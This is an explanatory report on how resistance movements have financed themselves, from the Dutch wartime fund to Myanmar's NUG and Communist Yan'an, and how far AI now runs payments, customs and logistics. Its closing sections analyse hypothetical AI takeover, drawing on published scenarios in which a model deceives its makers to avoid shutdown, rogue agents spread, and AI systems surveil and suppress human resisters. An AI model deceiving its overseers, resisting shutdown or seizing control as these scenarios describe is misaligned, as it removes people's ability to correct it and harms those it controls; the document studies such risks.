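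The NUG began selling bonds online in November 2021 and raised $6.3 million on the first day. Buyers, mostly Burmese people abroad, paid into accounts in the Czech Republic. Bloomberg's *Myanmar shadow government raises US$100mil to oppose junta* (2023) reports that the bonds pay no interest and that the NUG will repay them only if the revolution succeeds. Dutch lenders took a similar risk, but some had a guarantee from a government that the Allies recognised. Burmese buyers have only the NUG's promise, so their purchases are close to gifts. One buyer told VOA that she knew the bonds earned nothing and bought them because she trusted the NUG's leaders.

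By the end of 2022, Myanmar's National Unity Government (NUG) claimed to have raised more than $100 million, about 45% of it from bonds. Taxes brought in only about $1.4 million, from 38 of the country's 330 townships, while one donor gave $6 million. In much of the country the NUG could not tax people because the military was already taxing them.

The NUG also sells property it does not yet control. In May 2022 it sold $100 shares in a lakeside villa used by Min Aung Hlaing, the coup's leader, and raised $5 million. It then sold unbuilt flats on land in Yangon that the military still occupied. Buyers put down 30% and owe the rest once the NUG takes power. In February 2023 it took 6,500 orders in one day, at prices between $4,400 and $11,400. If every buyer paid the deposit, those orders brought in roughly $9 million to $22 million.

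That same month the NUG sold mining rights in Mogok, a gem-producing area, for $5 million. The buyer can start work only after the military's defeat, so this is a clear example of booty futures. Such deals were rare before 2013. The internet may have made them easier, at least for land, because a movement can now sell future flats to thousands of emigrants instead of finding one mining company willing to take the risk. Abuza points out that publishing a mine's location gives the military a reason to seize it and dig out the stones first.

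Unlike many past rebel groups in Myanmar, the NUG has renounced producing, trading or taxing illegal drugs. It presents itself as a lawful government, which probably matters to donors and foreign banks. Renouncing drug money also means giving up one of the country's largest sources of cash.

A large share of donations never reaches the National Unity Government (NUG). *Financing the Anti-military Resistance* (Zaw Tuseng, Zam Deih Khual and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,818 Burmese people at home and abroad in late 2023. It found that 67% had given money to the resistance. Some 39% had given directly to People's Defence Forces, the local armed groups formed after the coup, against 23% to the NUG. People who answer a survey about funding a revolution probably support it more than most, so the national share of donors is likely below 67%. The preference for local groups is more informative,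 and suggests that many donors wanted their money to go straight to people who were fighting.

The total raised is therefore unknown. In December 2022, according to Mizzima, the International Crisis Group estimated that the whole resistance had raised tens of millions of dollars, and possibly hundreds of millions. The NUG's finance ministry alone had raised over $150 million by September 2023, according to Abuza's *The National Unity Government's Revenue Denial Strategy*. By comparison, the military's official budget for 2023–24 was $2.7 billion. The NUG spent more than 80% of its first $100 million on the war, and a senior official told Abuza in 2023 that the $100 million was already gone.

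### Moving money around the junta's banks

The National Unity Government (NUG) holds money from its bond sales in Tether, a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar. This keeps the money out of Myanmar's banks, but arms dealers and families in Myanmar mostly want kyat, the national currency, or dollars in cash, so someone still has to convert the Tether.

In June 2022 the NUG launched its own digital kyat and a phone application, NUGPay, to hold it. Users buy digital kyat from authorised agents in Myanmar and at least six other countries, so the system depends on those agents being honest and having enough cash. By April 2023 about $5.3 million worth was in circulation. According to Frontier Myanmar, users can pay by scanning a code, without revealing a phone or account number. But the junta outlawed the application, so anyone found with it on their phone, at a checkpoint for example,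 still risked arrest.

Later claims about NUGPay are hard to believe. MoeMaKa's *Myanmar Domestic News Updates* (2025) relays an NUG statement that it had delivered more than 2.65 trillion kyat in aid to over 38,000 users. That would be almost $1 billion, or about $26,000 per user, at the exchange rate NUGPay used in early 2023, so a mistake in the units is more likely.

In July 2023 the NUG opened an online bank, the Spring Development Bank, which is under the NUG's interim central bank but is legally registered in a third country, according to RFA's *Springing into action*. The bank says it handled more than $2.44 billion in transactions in its first three years, the Burmese news organisation DVB reported in August 2026. That figure measures turnover, so it counts the same dollar each time somebody moves it. The bank raised a little over $25 million for the revolution, about 1% of that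 turnover, through two sales of digital shares.

DVB's report suggests that the bank is better at transferring money than at exchanging it. One customer praised its free international transfers and choice of ten currencies, but customers also wanted faster ways to exchange digital money and direct links with foreign banks.

Many people use hundi instead, an old informal system in which a dealer takes money in one place and a partner pays it out in another. It leaves no bank record of who paid whom, but Zaw Tuseng and colleagues found that people complained of high fees and not knowing whom to trust.

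### Closed accounts and arrested donors

Myanmar's military limited cash withdrawals after the coup, which pushed people towards mobile payments that it could monitor. KBZPay and WavePay, two of the main services, became a common way to donate to anti-junta forces, and the authorities then began closing accounts. A fighter in Sagaing, in the northwest, told Frontier Myanmar in 2022 that his battalion had lost all its contributions and had to delay its missions. RFA's *Myanmar shutters 700 mobile bank accounts suspected of funding anti-junta forces* counted at least 721 closures in one month.

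International Crisis Group judged in *Crowdfunding a War* (2022) that the resistance had crowdfunded successfully despite these closures. In Zaw Tuseng and colleagues' survey, though, safety concerns were the main barrier to giving, and donors said they feared official monitoring of transactions in particular.

That fear was well founded in 2026. In September the military-backed government that had succeeded the junta arrested 21 people for sending money to a fundraising website linked to the NUG. State media said investigators had identified more than 2,700 alleged donors and would confiscate the accounts involved, according to Reuters' *Myanmar arrests 21 over alleged donations to opposition-linked fundraising platform* (2026). It is unclear from the reports how investigators got the names. Van Hall's fund lost 82 people over several years. The Myanmar investigation identified more than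 thirty times as many people, although far fewer of them have been arrested so far and giving money is less dangerous than delivering it.

Controls on transfers from abroad have been less consistent. DMG's *Severe impacts loom if Myanmar digital payment systems blocked abroad* (2026) reports that in late August the central bank told payment companies to block people overseas from using Myanmar's mobile payment services. DVB reported that the order had still not taken effect in practice by mid-October. A block would also have cut off foreign income that many families depend on, which may be why the authorities hesitated.

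Foreign banks have unintentionally made it harder to send money to Myanmar's resistance. On 13 October the US Treasury announced a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America for breaking money-laundering and sanctions rules. The case had almost nothing to do with Myanmar, but a member of a former political prisoners' group told DVB that banks had since tightened their checks and were suspending transfers to Thailand if the payment reference mentioned Myanmar or the border. Groups that supply the resistance from Thailand went back to hundi. This is one activist's account, from only a few days after the penalty, so it may not describe a lasting change.

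The most severe recent measure affected people in territory the military had already lost. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, holds most of Rakhine State in the west. All the bank branches there closed after fighting broke out in 2023, and residents came to rely on mobile payments. KBZ Bank accounts in townships the group holds began to close on 27 November 2026, and the KPay and Wave Pay services stopped working, according to DVB. One money-transfer agent guessed that about 70% of users had lost access. She had more than 40 million kyat locked in her account and could no longer do business.

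KBZ told customers that the closures were a temporary measure against money laundering and that they should visit a branch. Customers in Rakhine would have to cross the front line to reach one, and one customer feared being arrested on arrival. Displaced families who lived on money from relatives abroad stopped receiving it. The military could do this without sending troops into the area, because the Arakan Army had taken the land but still depended on the other side's payment system.

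### Yan'an's own money, and the opium behind it

The Chinese Communists at Yan'an went further towards a separate economy. From 1937 Yan'an was the capital of the Shaan-Gan-Ning Border Region, a poor area of northwestern China with about 1.4 million people. The Communists had just agreed to fight Japan alongside their former enemies, the Nationalists, who ran China's recognised government and issued its currency. Under this agreement the Nationalists subsidised the Communist army. The subsidy and donations from elsewhere in China and abroad supplied more than half of the region's revenue until 1940.

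Relations then broke down. The Nationalists blockaded the region, and around the start of 1941 they stopped paying. The Communists responded by roughly doubling the grain tax and putting soldiers to work on the land. They also banned the Nationalist currency inside the region and had their own bank issue notes to replace it.

A government can make people in its territory use its money by accepting it for taxes and punishing those who refuse it, but it cannot make outsiders take it. The region needed cotton, cloth and medicine from sellers outside the blockade, who wanted Nationalist currency. The region's bank also printed notes to cover its government's deficit, and prices rose so fast that in 1944 the authorities introduced a new note worth twenty of the old ones.

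The region therefore had to export. Its main legal export was salt, but it also sold opium, according to the historian Chen Yung-fa's 1995 essay *The Blooming Poppy under the Red Sun*. Chen found entries in the region's financial records for a "special product", sometimes called "soap", and argued that they referred to opium. By his figures, opium brought in between a quarter and two-fifths of government revenue in several years of the early 1940s. The authorities banned people in the region from smoking it and sold it outside to earn the currency they needed for imports.

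The official story of Yan'an credits hard work and self-reliance, and the soldiers' farming certainly mattered. The code words in the Communists' financial records leave some doubt about the opium trade, and high inflation makes any estimate of opium's share of revenue approximate. But Peter Vladimirov, a Soviet envoy at Yan'an, also described the trade in his diary. The diary would be weak evidence alone, because Moscow published it in the 1970s, while on bad terms with Mao. The financial records are harder to dismiss because the Communists kept them for their own use.

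The opium trade relied on merchants who could cross the blockade, and probably on Nationalist soldiers who let them through for a share. As in Sierra Leone and Cambodia, people on both sides could profit from the same goods. Yan'an's currency made its government less dependent on Nationalist banks, but opium was contraband finance, and the region would have struggled to buy imports without it.

Holding territory also gave the enemy something to attack. Nationalist troops captured Yan'an in March 1947, but by then the Communists held much larger areas elsewhere, and they won the civil war two years later.

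### Insiders, allies, cash and territory

| | Dutch resistance | Myanmar's NUG | Yan'an |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insiders in the banks** | Bankers who lent money, and central bank staff who swapped the notes | No known equivalent | Not needed once it had its own bank |
| **Outside allies** | A recognised government in London that guaranteed loans | Emigrants, but no government that pays its costs | Nationalist subsidies and donations until about 1940 |
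| **Use of cash** | Couriers carried it to recipients | Scarce, so people used mobile payments or hundi | Its own paper notes, with taxes in grain |
| **Territory** | None | Some, but it yielded little tax | A region of about 1.4 million people |

These selected cases probably make the task look easier than it is. Movements that failed early leave fewer records, partly because their members had good reason to burn them. We know about van Hall's receipts because his side won and lenders came forward to be repaid, but an unknown number of similar schemes may have ended with the first arrest.

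Insiders seem to have helped the Dutch more than any other single advantage. A handful of people at the central bank brought in more than five times as much money as all the fund's loans. But this kind of help is hard to plan for, because it depends on particular employees who are willing to risk their lives and whom the bank trusts with something valuable that they can remove unnoticed.

Cash protected the Dutch fund better than digital payments have protected donors in Myanmar. The Germans had to catch couriers one at a time, while a government that controls a payment network can close thousands of accounts in a week. But a government can also cancel banknotes, as India's did with those held by the Maoists. The Germans could have done something similar, but it would have disrupted an economy they were using themselves. Concern about such disruption may also explain why Myanmar's authorities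 did not carry out the overseas block in August but were willing to cut off Rakhine, where they had little left to lose.

Territory helped Yan'an because its government could tax in grain and enforce its own currency. In Rakhine, the Arakan Army controls the land but has no independent way to make payments, so a bank outside the area could shut down much of its trade. Replacing the enemy's currency can lead to inflation, as it did in Yan'an, and even a government that manages it needs something to sell abroad.

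Outside allies mattered partly because they made promises of repayment believable. The Dutch borrowed most easily from banks that had London's guarantee, and by 1944 the bankers could see the Allied armies approaching. The NUG has to persuade people to buy its bonds and flats based on its own prospects. Bond sales had slowed by April 2023, which officials attributed to buyers choosing property instead. When a movement raises money this way, a run of defeats may frighten off lenders just when it most needs to replace its losses.

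## How far do AI systems run payments, trade and logistics today?

In late 2026, software approves or declines card payments and places some companies' orders without human review. In customs and money-laundering checks, it mostly advises the people who make the final decision, and people still do most of the physical work of moving goods. A large part of the world economy also leaves few records for such software to use. More than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, and about 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile money company.

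Software can have three different roles. It can flag something for a person to check, recommend an action that a person can reject, or act without anyone's approval. All three are in use:

| Activity | Usual role of the software | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Acts: approves or declines each payment | Handle complaints and unusual cases |
| Money-laundering checks | Flags accounts | Investigate, and decide whether to report them |
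| Customs | Flags risky shipments | Open containers and settle disputes |
| Delivery routes | Recommends a route | Drive and carry the parcels |
| Restocking shops | Recommends orders or places them | Make, pack and shelve the goods |
| Driverless freight | Acts, on selected routes | Load, inspect and repair the vehicles |

### How well software detects suspicious payments

Fraud detection is one of the older uses of AI in finance, as the SME Finance Forum's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2026) notes. Money laundering is harder to spot than payments with a stolen card, because each transfer may look ordinary and the money may pass through several banks.

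*Project Hertha*, a joint test by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, measured how well software detects money laundering. The team simulated a year of payments between 1.8 million accounts and planted 2,000 laundering schemes, so that about 1% of accounts were illicit. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. Banks using only their own customers' data found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system, which has data on transfers between all the banks but less on each customer, found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own data, they found 49%.

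The models flagged about as many accounts as were illicit and found 49% of the illicit ones, so about 51% of the flagged accounts were innocent. In a country with 50 million accounts, that would put roughly 255,000 innocent account holders under suspicion.

Flagging fewer accounts reduces false alarms but misses more crime. Of the 500 accounts that the payment system's model ranked as riskiest, only 5% were innocent. When the model flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were innocent. New kinds of scheme were harder to find. Even working together, the banks and the payment system caught only 41% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes, compared with 57% in familiar ones. Models that had no past cases to learn from found only 6% of illicit accounts overall.

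These results are probably better than a real bank would get, because experts designed the simulated crimes, the training data labelled known schemes correctly, and the test left out business accounts. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that up to 95% of the alerts from many banks' existing systems are false. A speaker quoted in RegTech Analyst's *AI governance takes centre stage in payments* described cases where AI cleared nearly 70% of false alerts. But if 950 of 1,000 alerts are false, clearing 70% of those leaves 285 false alerts and 50 real ones, so about 85% of the remaining alerts would still be false.

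False alarms become a much bigger problem when the activity is rare. If the combined system in the Hertha test were equally accurate at finding an activity that involved only one account in 10,000, it would flag more than 100 innocent accounts for every one it correctly identified. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged account to avoid closing mostly innocent people's accounts.

### Who can freeze money

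Banks can freeze accounts with or without AI. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze roughly C$8 million belonging to people linked to the truckers' protests, under emergency powers that did not require a court order.

Companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, have similar power. Tether can use a function in its token's code to stop a particular address from sending or receiving it (DL News, *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime*). In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes and its competitor Circle froze $1.1 billion, after requests from Binance and the US government. The two companies' main tokens make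 up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation.

Together they froze about 41% of the stolen money. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze funds, and IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) reported that $2.4 billion in those currencies might be out of reach.

People requested the Binance freezes, but software increasingly helps choose targets. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, explains that Tether may also act on its own risk analysis, without a police request, and that monitoring systems can flag an address for being close to illicit money. In November, Tether joined the TRON payment network and the analysis company Chainalysis in a plan to freeze criminal funds before anyone reports them. *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026) reports that the plan had no verified results at its launch.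 It puts Tether's total freezes at over $7 billion, up from the $4.4 billion that Tether (2026) had announced in April.

Myanmar's National Unity Government keeps bond money in Tether, which protects it from being frozen by the junta but not by the company that issues the tokens.

### Purchases by AI agents

An AI shopping agent can choose a product and pay for it on a customer's behalf. Mastercard has launched a service for this called Agent Pay. Visa had more than 100 partners and had completed hundreds of controlled trial purchases in live settings, according to BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026*. In April, PYMNTS (2026) reported Visa's prediction that millions of consumers would use shopping agents by the 2026 holiday season. At the time, 48% of consumers were at least somewhat interested in having an agent buy groceries or plan meals, though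 that does not mean they would trust an agent with a bank card.

Businesses may adopt AI payment agents faster than consumers do. PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Ready Infrastructure for Agentic Commerce at Scale* found that card networks did not expect an immediate change in how consumers pay. Visa instead pointed to payments between companies, where an agent can start a payment from an invoice or contract and manage the approvals itself. A company that allows this lets software make payments rather than only recommend them, although it can still set spending limits and cancel the agent's access.

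### Customs

Customs officers cannot open every container, so they use risk scores to decide which ones to inspect. The WTO's *Big data, data analytics, artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022) reports that about half of customs authorities used some combination of these technologies by 2022 and that the rest planned to. That figure combines simple data analysis with more advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of how much officers rely on the scores. The World Customs Organization's *Detailed Report on The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists accountability and trust among the reasons to keep a person involved in decisions.

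Risk scores can be quite accurate for one common kind of fraud, declaring goods below their real value to avoid duty. *DATE* (Kim et al., 2020) tested a model on five years of import records, and 2.24% of the test shipments were fraudulent. If officers had inspected only the riskiest 1% of shipments, 92.7% of the inspections would have found fraud. They would have recovered 49.3% of the missing revenue but caught only about 41% of the fraudulent shipments, because there were more than twice as many fraudulent shipments as inspections.

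Any fraud that inspectors had missed would count as honest trade in such a test. The model also scores declarations, so it cannot flag goods that cross a border without one. Many of the goods that rebels sell, including much of eastern Congo's gold, leave undeclared.

### Warehouses and freight

Automated ordering is older than the current generation of AI. In 2017 *The Economist* reported that the German retailer Otto let software buy about 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human involvement. The software predicted what would sell in the next 30 days with about 90% accuracy. Automated route planning is also well established. The parcel company UPS says its system, ORION, saves about 100 million miles of driving a year, but drivers still make the deliveries.

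Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025, when it still had about 1.5 million employees. Its Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the kinds of items in Amazon's warehouses and needed a person's help with the rest.

Driverless freight works best on simple, maintained routes. Rio Tinto has run driverless iron ore trains on its own railway in Western Australia since 2018. The trucking company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. The United States had more than two million heavy-truck drivers at the time. Unpaved roads in eastern Congo are much harder for driverless vehicles, and porters there still carry coltan out of the mines on their backs.

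People usually still have to handle the goods, even where software makes all the business decisions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office. Claude ordered stock and set prices, but it had to ask people to fill the shelves. Newer models are much better at ordering and pricing but still need people for the physical work. Workers also load mixed cargo, carry parcels upstairs, pick delicate fruit, open suspicious containers and repair the robots. A warehouse may need fewer workers than before, but it can stop if the rest refuse to work.

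### Cash, informal work and people without accounts

Cash is still common in rich countries. The European Central Bank found that people in the euro area used it for 52% of purchases in shops and other physical places in 2024, and for 39% of their total value. In the United States, the Federal Reserve found that cash made up 14% of consumers' payments that year. The American figure includes bills and online purchases, so the gap in shopping habits is smaller than it looks.

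The difference between rich and poor countries is larger for informal employment. The International Labour Organization's *Women and Men in the Informal Economy* (2023) estimated that 58% of the world's workers, about two billion people, were informally employed. The share is about nine in ten in low-income countries and fewer than one in five in high-income ones.

Estimates of informal output are less certain, because researchers infer it from indicators such as demand for cash. Medina and Schneider (2018), in *Shadow Economies Around the World*, estimated that it averaged 32% of GDP across 158 countries between 1991 and 2015, ranging from about 7% in Switzerland to more than 60% in Bolivia and Zimbabwe.

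Food that a family grows and eats involves no payment. More than half of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with about 3% in high-income countries. *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?* (Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini, 2021) estimates that 84% of the world's 608 million farms are smaller than two hectares and that they produce about 35% of the world's food. Many of these small farms sell part of their harvest, so the share of food that never reaches a market is below 35%.

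The World Bank's *Global Findex 2025* found that 79% of adults had a bank or mobile money account in 2024. Poorer countries are catching up partly through phones. In sub-Saharan Africa, 40% of adults had a mobile money account, up from 27% three years earlier. These accounts are convenient, but a phone company or a government can monitor and close them, as people in Myanmar's Rakhine State found in November.

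These figures overlap, so adding them would greatly exaggerate how much of the economy is independent of AI. An informal worker can be a delivery driver whose every trip is tracked by an app. A customer can pay cash for bread in a supermarket that uses software to order its flour. About 900 million of the 1.3 billion adults without an account have a mobile phone.

The part of the economy that doesn't depend on these systems is still much larger in poor countries. A village that grows maize and trades for cash could still feed itself if it lost its phone network, at least until it needed fuel, fertiliser or medicine. Few people in a large city could do that, even with plenty of cash.

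### What payment, phone and satellite data can reveal

Payment records can single out most people even with their names removed. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) examined three months of nameless card records for 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Anyone doing this would already need to know about those four purchases from another source, such as receipts or social media.

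Phone records can also roughly indicate a person's wealth. For *Predicting Poverty and Wealth from Mobile Phone Metadata*, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) surveyed 856 phone users in Rwanda and trained a model to predict their answers from how they used their phones. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.68, so the model accounted for a little under half of the variation in wealth between people. Its averages for whole districts were much more accurate, because individual errors partly cancel out.

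*Combining Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Predict Poverty* (Jean et al., 2016) explained up to 75% of the variation in wealth between local areas in five African countries, but its method could not distinguish a rich household from a poor one next door. Satellites are better at showing large physical changes, such as the slowdown in forest clearance around some of eastern Congo's mines after buyers left.

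Togo's government used phone data to choose who would receive emergency payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) found that this approach wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the location-based methods the government had considered. But it would have wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than a full register of households. Phone data were useful because Togo had no such register, but they could not identify people without phones.

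These studies all either predict things that a survey can check, such as wealth, or match a person to a record. Working out why someone bought something is harder. A trader's payments may show a purchase of ten tonnes of maize, but the maize could feed a school, a refugee camp or a rebel group. An investigator would need to find out who received it, which in a cash economy usually requires asking somebody.

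## Could resisters supply themselves in an AI-run economy?

People resisting an AI-run economy could probably feed themselves for years if the AI systems still depended on millions of human workers. They probably could not hold out for long against systems that needed no human workers and had a use for the resisters' land. If AI ran only some countries, how long resisters could hold out would depend largely on whether a neighbouring country outside its control would supply them.

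These answers are inferences from past civil wars and published AI scenarios. There seems to be no research on how such a resistance would pay for food and weapons. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. Research at RAND, an American policy institute, has mostly covered what governments should do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines emergency planning, and *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveys 24 experts on laws and policies. The nearest thing to an account of resistance is a short story in Small Wars Journal (2025), in which the underground relies on sympathisers inside the AI's systems.

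### Three versions of the scenario

In a hypothetical AI-run economy, AI systems approve payments, match buyers with sellers and route goods, and people cannot overrule them. In this scenario, the systems have no concern for people beyond the work people do for them, and the resisters are a minority who want to put people back in charge.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to this point, with no seizure of power. Companies and governments hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until the economy no longer needs people and may stop producing what they need. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from 2025, describes a much faster route, in which a company's most capable model deceives its makers, designs its own successor and gains so much influence over the US government that nobody shuts it down.

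According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios also cited recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

For anyone trying to resist, the most important difference between scenarios is how many people the AI systems still need. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in January 2026 that AI might take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how management software might hire people for such work through gig platforms and send detailed instructions to their phones.

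Later, AI systems might be able to operate without people. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Robots would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how this could happen, with AI first managing the human workers who build the robots and industry then doubling in size repeatedly without needing more human labour.

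In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, estimate when AI systems could do without people. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people, but thinks it more likely than not that they could do without any within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, partly because robots are expensive to build and repair.

AI might also run only some countries, or several rival systems might share control. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind it.

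The table sets out how far the conditions that helped past rebels might hold in each version.

| What past rebels relied on | AI needs many people | AI needs nobody | AI runs only some countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside buyers | None, though people inside can trade | None | Neighbouring countries |
| Officials to bribe | Wherever people still do the work | None | Mostly outside the AI's territory |
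| Porous borders | Nowhere outside to reach | Nowhere outside to reach | Possibly, if one side leaves them open |
| Cash | Works while people accept it | Barter at most | Foreign currency |
| Sanctuary | Among workers the AI cannot spare | Land the AI has no use for | Across the border |
| An opponent for whom total control costs too much | Yes, because mass arrests lose workers | Only if force is expensive | Yes, if it risks war with other countries |

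### Food

Resisters would have their best chance with food. Past rebels mostly ate what nearby farmers grew, which required no bank, foreign buyer or smuggler. At typical African yields, one square kilometre of maize feeds about 1,000 people. A satellite could easily spot a field that size, but the image would not show who eats the crop. Most of the world's farms are tiny, so resisters could live on small shares of many ordinary harvests. To cut them off, the AI systems would have to find out who received the grain, or stop the farming.

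AIs might stop resisters from supplying themselves without meaning to attack anyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities become unaffordable while the economy grows. Something similar happened to working animals in the United States, where most of the horses and mules disappeared, without anyone attacking them, after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

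Farmers who relied on bought fertiliser, seed and diesel would struggle sooner, because an economy that served few human customers might stop supplying them. Cities would be worse off still. At the same maize yields, a city of a million people would need around 1,000 square kilometres of fields and about 600 tonnes of grain trucked in each day. A resistance that could feed itself would therefore be mostly rural, and strongest in places that had never depended much on the official economy.

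### Weapons, and the power to stop work

Automating the army would remove many of the soldiers whom rebels now ambush or bribe to get weapons. Resisters might capture a drone, but one that needed remote authorisation to work would be much less useful to them than a stolen rifle. Rifles already in private hands would still work as long as ammunition lasted.

Resisters' attacks would also achieve less against an automated force, because it would lose machines rather than soldiers who have to be replaced and whose families mourn them. The attacks would matter only if the damage were large compared with what the AI systems could produce.

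*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models two sources of people's leverage over an AI, the share of its output that depends on them and the share they could make it lose in a conflict. In the model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two shares together exceed the share of resources that people need to stay that well off.

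Suppose, as an illustration, that people need 20% of all resources. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without their help and they could destroy another 5%, it could lose 35% in total, so a deal is possible. If it would lose only 10% without their help, the total is 15%, which is too little. The damage people can do also matters less as the AI's output grows. If output rises tenfold, the same destruction removes 0.5% of it instead of 5%.

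While the AI still depends on workers, refusing to work would probably hurt it more than shooting at it. The Dutch resistance supported railway workers during the strike of 1944, and people striking against AI systems would also need food and money for their families, but would have little use for guns. The strike would have to be broad because, as Mohseni shows, the AI's dependence on a group protects that group only if the AI cannot get the same work from somebody else. If several groups can do the work, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A strike fund would have to support enough of these groups to prevent that, which would take a far larger organisation than the Dutch one.

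Governments have stronger options. In a paper for RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three ways the United States might counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. The first two are far beyond a resistance movement's means, and they would also cut off many of the payments and deliveries its supporters needed.

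### Money

Resisters would find money harder to replace than food. If AI systems ran trade in every country, no foreign buyer would be willing to ignore where goods came from, and resisters could sell only to other people living under the same systems.

Resisters might have plenty to sell, since even grain would be contraband if a farmer traded it outside the official market. But their customers would have less and less money. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and think this share could fall towards zero as AI takes over their work. People might then live on state benefits or income from capital, which AI systems could monitor and stop. A movement that depended on taxes or donations would become poorer along with its supporters.

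Cash would help until the AI systems cancelled the banknotes, as India's government did in 2016. Resisters could then barter, use gold or print their own notes, but they would struggle to get people to accept the notes unless they held territory, as the Chinese Communists did around Yan'an. Whatever they used as payment, they could buy only from willing sellers. They could get maize and repairs from villagers, but even with gold they could not buy antibiotics from an unstaffed factory if the AI systems running it refused to deal with them.

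Borrowing would be difficult too. Without a likely route to victory or a government to guarantee their loans, resisters would have to rely on gifts.

Insiders like those at the Dutch central bank would be scarce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that successfully controlled AI officials do not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Human insiders would remain wherever people still drove trucks, guarded warehouses or repaired machines. They would also remain if the AI were only a tool of a small ruling group. As Mohseni says, the bargain would then be with the people who control the AI, and some of them might be open to bribes or persuasion.

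AI systems could conceivably become insiders themselves. A system competing with another for land or chips might find human allies useful, much as Guinea's government found it useful to arm the rebels fighting Charles Taylor in neighbouring Liberia. But the system would have no reason to keep helping its human allies once it had defeated or made peace with its rival.

A neighbouring country outside AI control could buy the resisters' goods, hold their money, sell them ammunition and give them somewhere to retreat. It might not dare to, because the AI-run economy might be its largest trading partner and could also attack it. Much would depend on its own technology. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives extraordinary AI powers to only one side, and asks what would happen if both sides had them. A neighbour with comparable AI could protect a supply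 route, though it would first have to keep control of its own systems.

### Why resisters might last

The resisters' best hope of supplying themselves lies in the jobs that Lee argues machines cannot do entirely on their own. Someone has to work at a particular mine in Chile, climb a telephone pole or run a cable through a crawl space, and these tasks are scattered all over the world. Lee can imagine an AI directing people through cameras and earpieces, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers. The AI would have to keep them fed and let them travel. They would handle food, fuel and vehicles every day, and could divert some to the resistance.

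These workers would also have knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out much of the rest by trial and error. Until AI has this knowledge, a massacre would be self-defeating. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* makes a similar argument about electricity. People run the power plants, so an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself.

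The resisters would also start with a large informal economy, where many transactions leave little trace. The AI systems might harm themselves by suppressing informal trade if their own workers depended on it for food.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment*, mainly on the grounds that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Strikes, shortages and wars could interrupt that progress, which may help the resisters, because the AI systems would need people for longer if robotics were delayed.

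### Why they might not

In an AI-run economy, the state could close many of the gaps in today's surveillance. It could combine payment, phone and satellite data with cameras and cheap drones, and it would not run short of investigators. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any real pressure on the government.

Well-resourced opponents might struggle too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had already spread as widely as the scenario supposed. The participants were playing a government with an army and intelligence agencies,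 which a resistance movement would lack.

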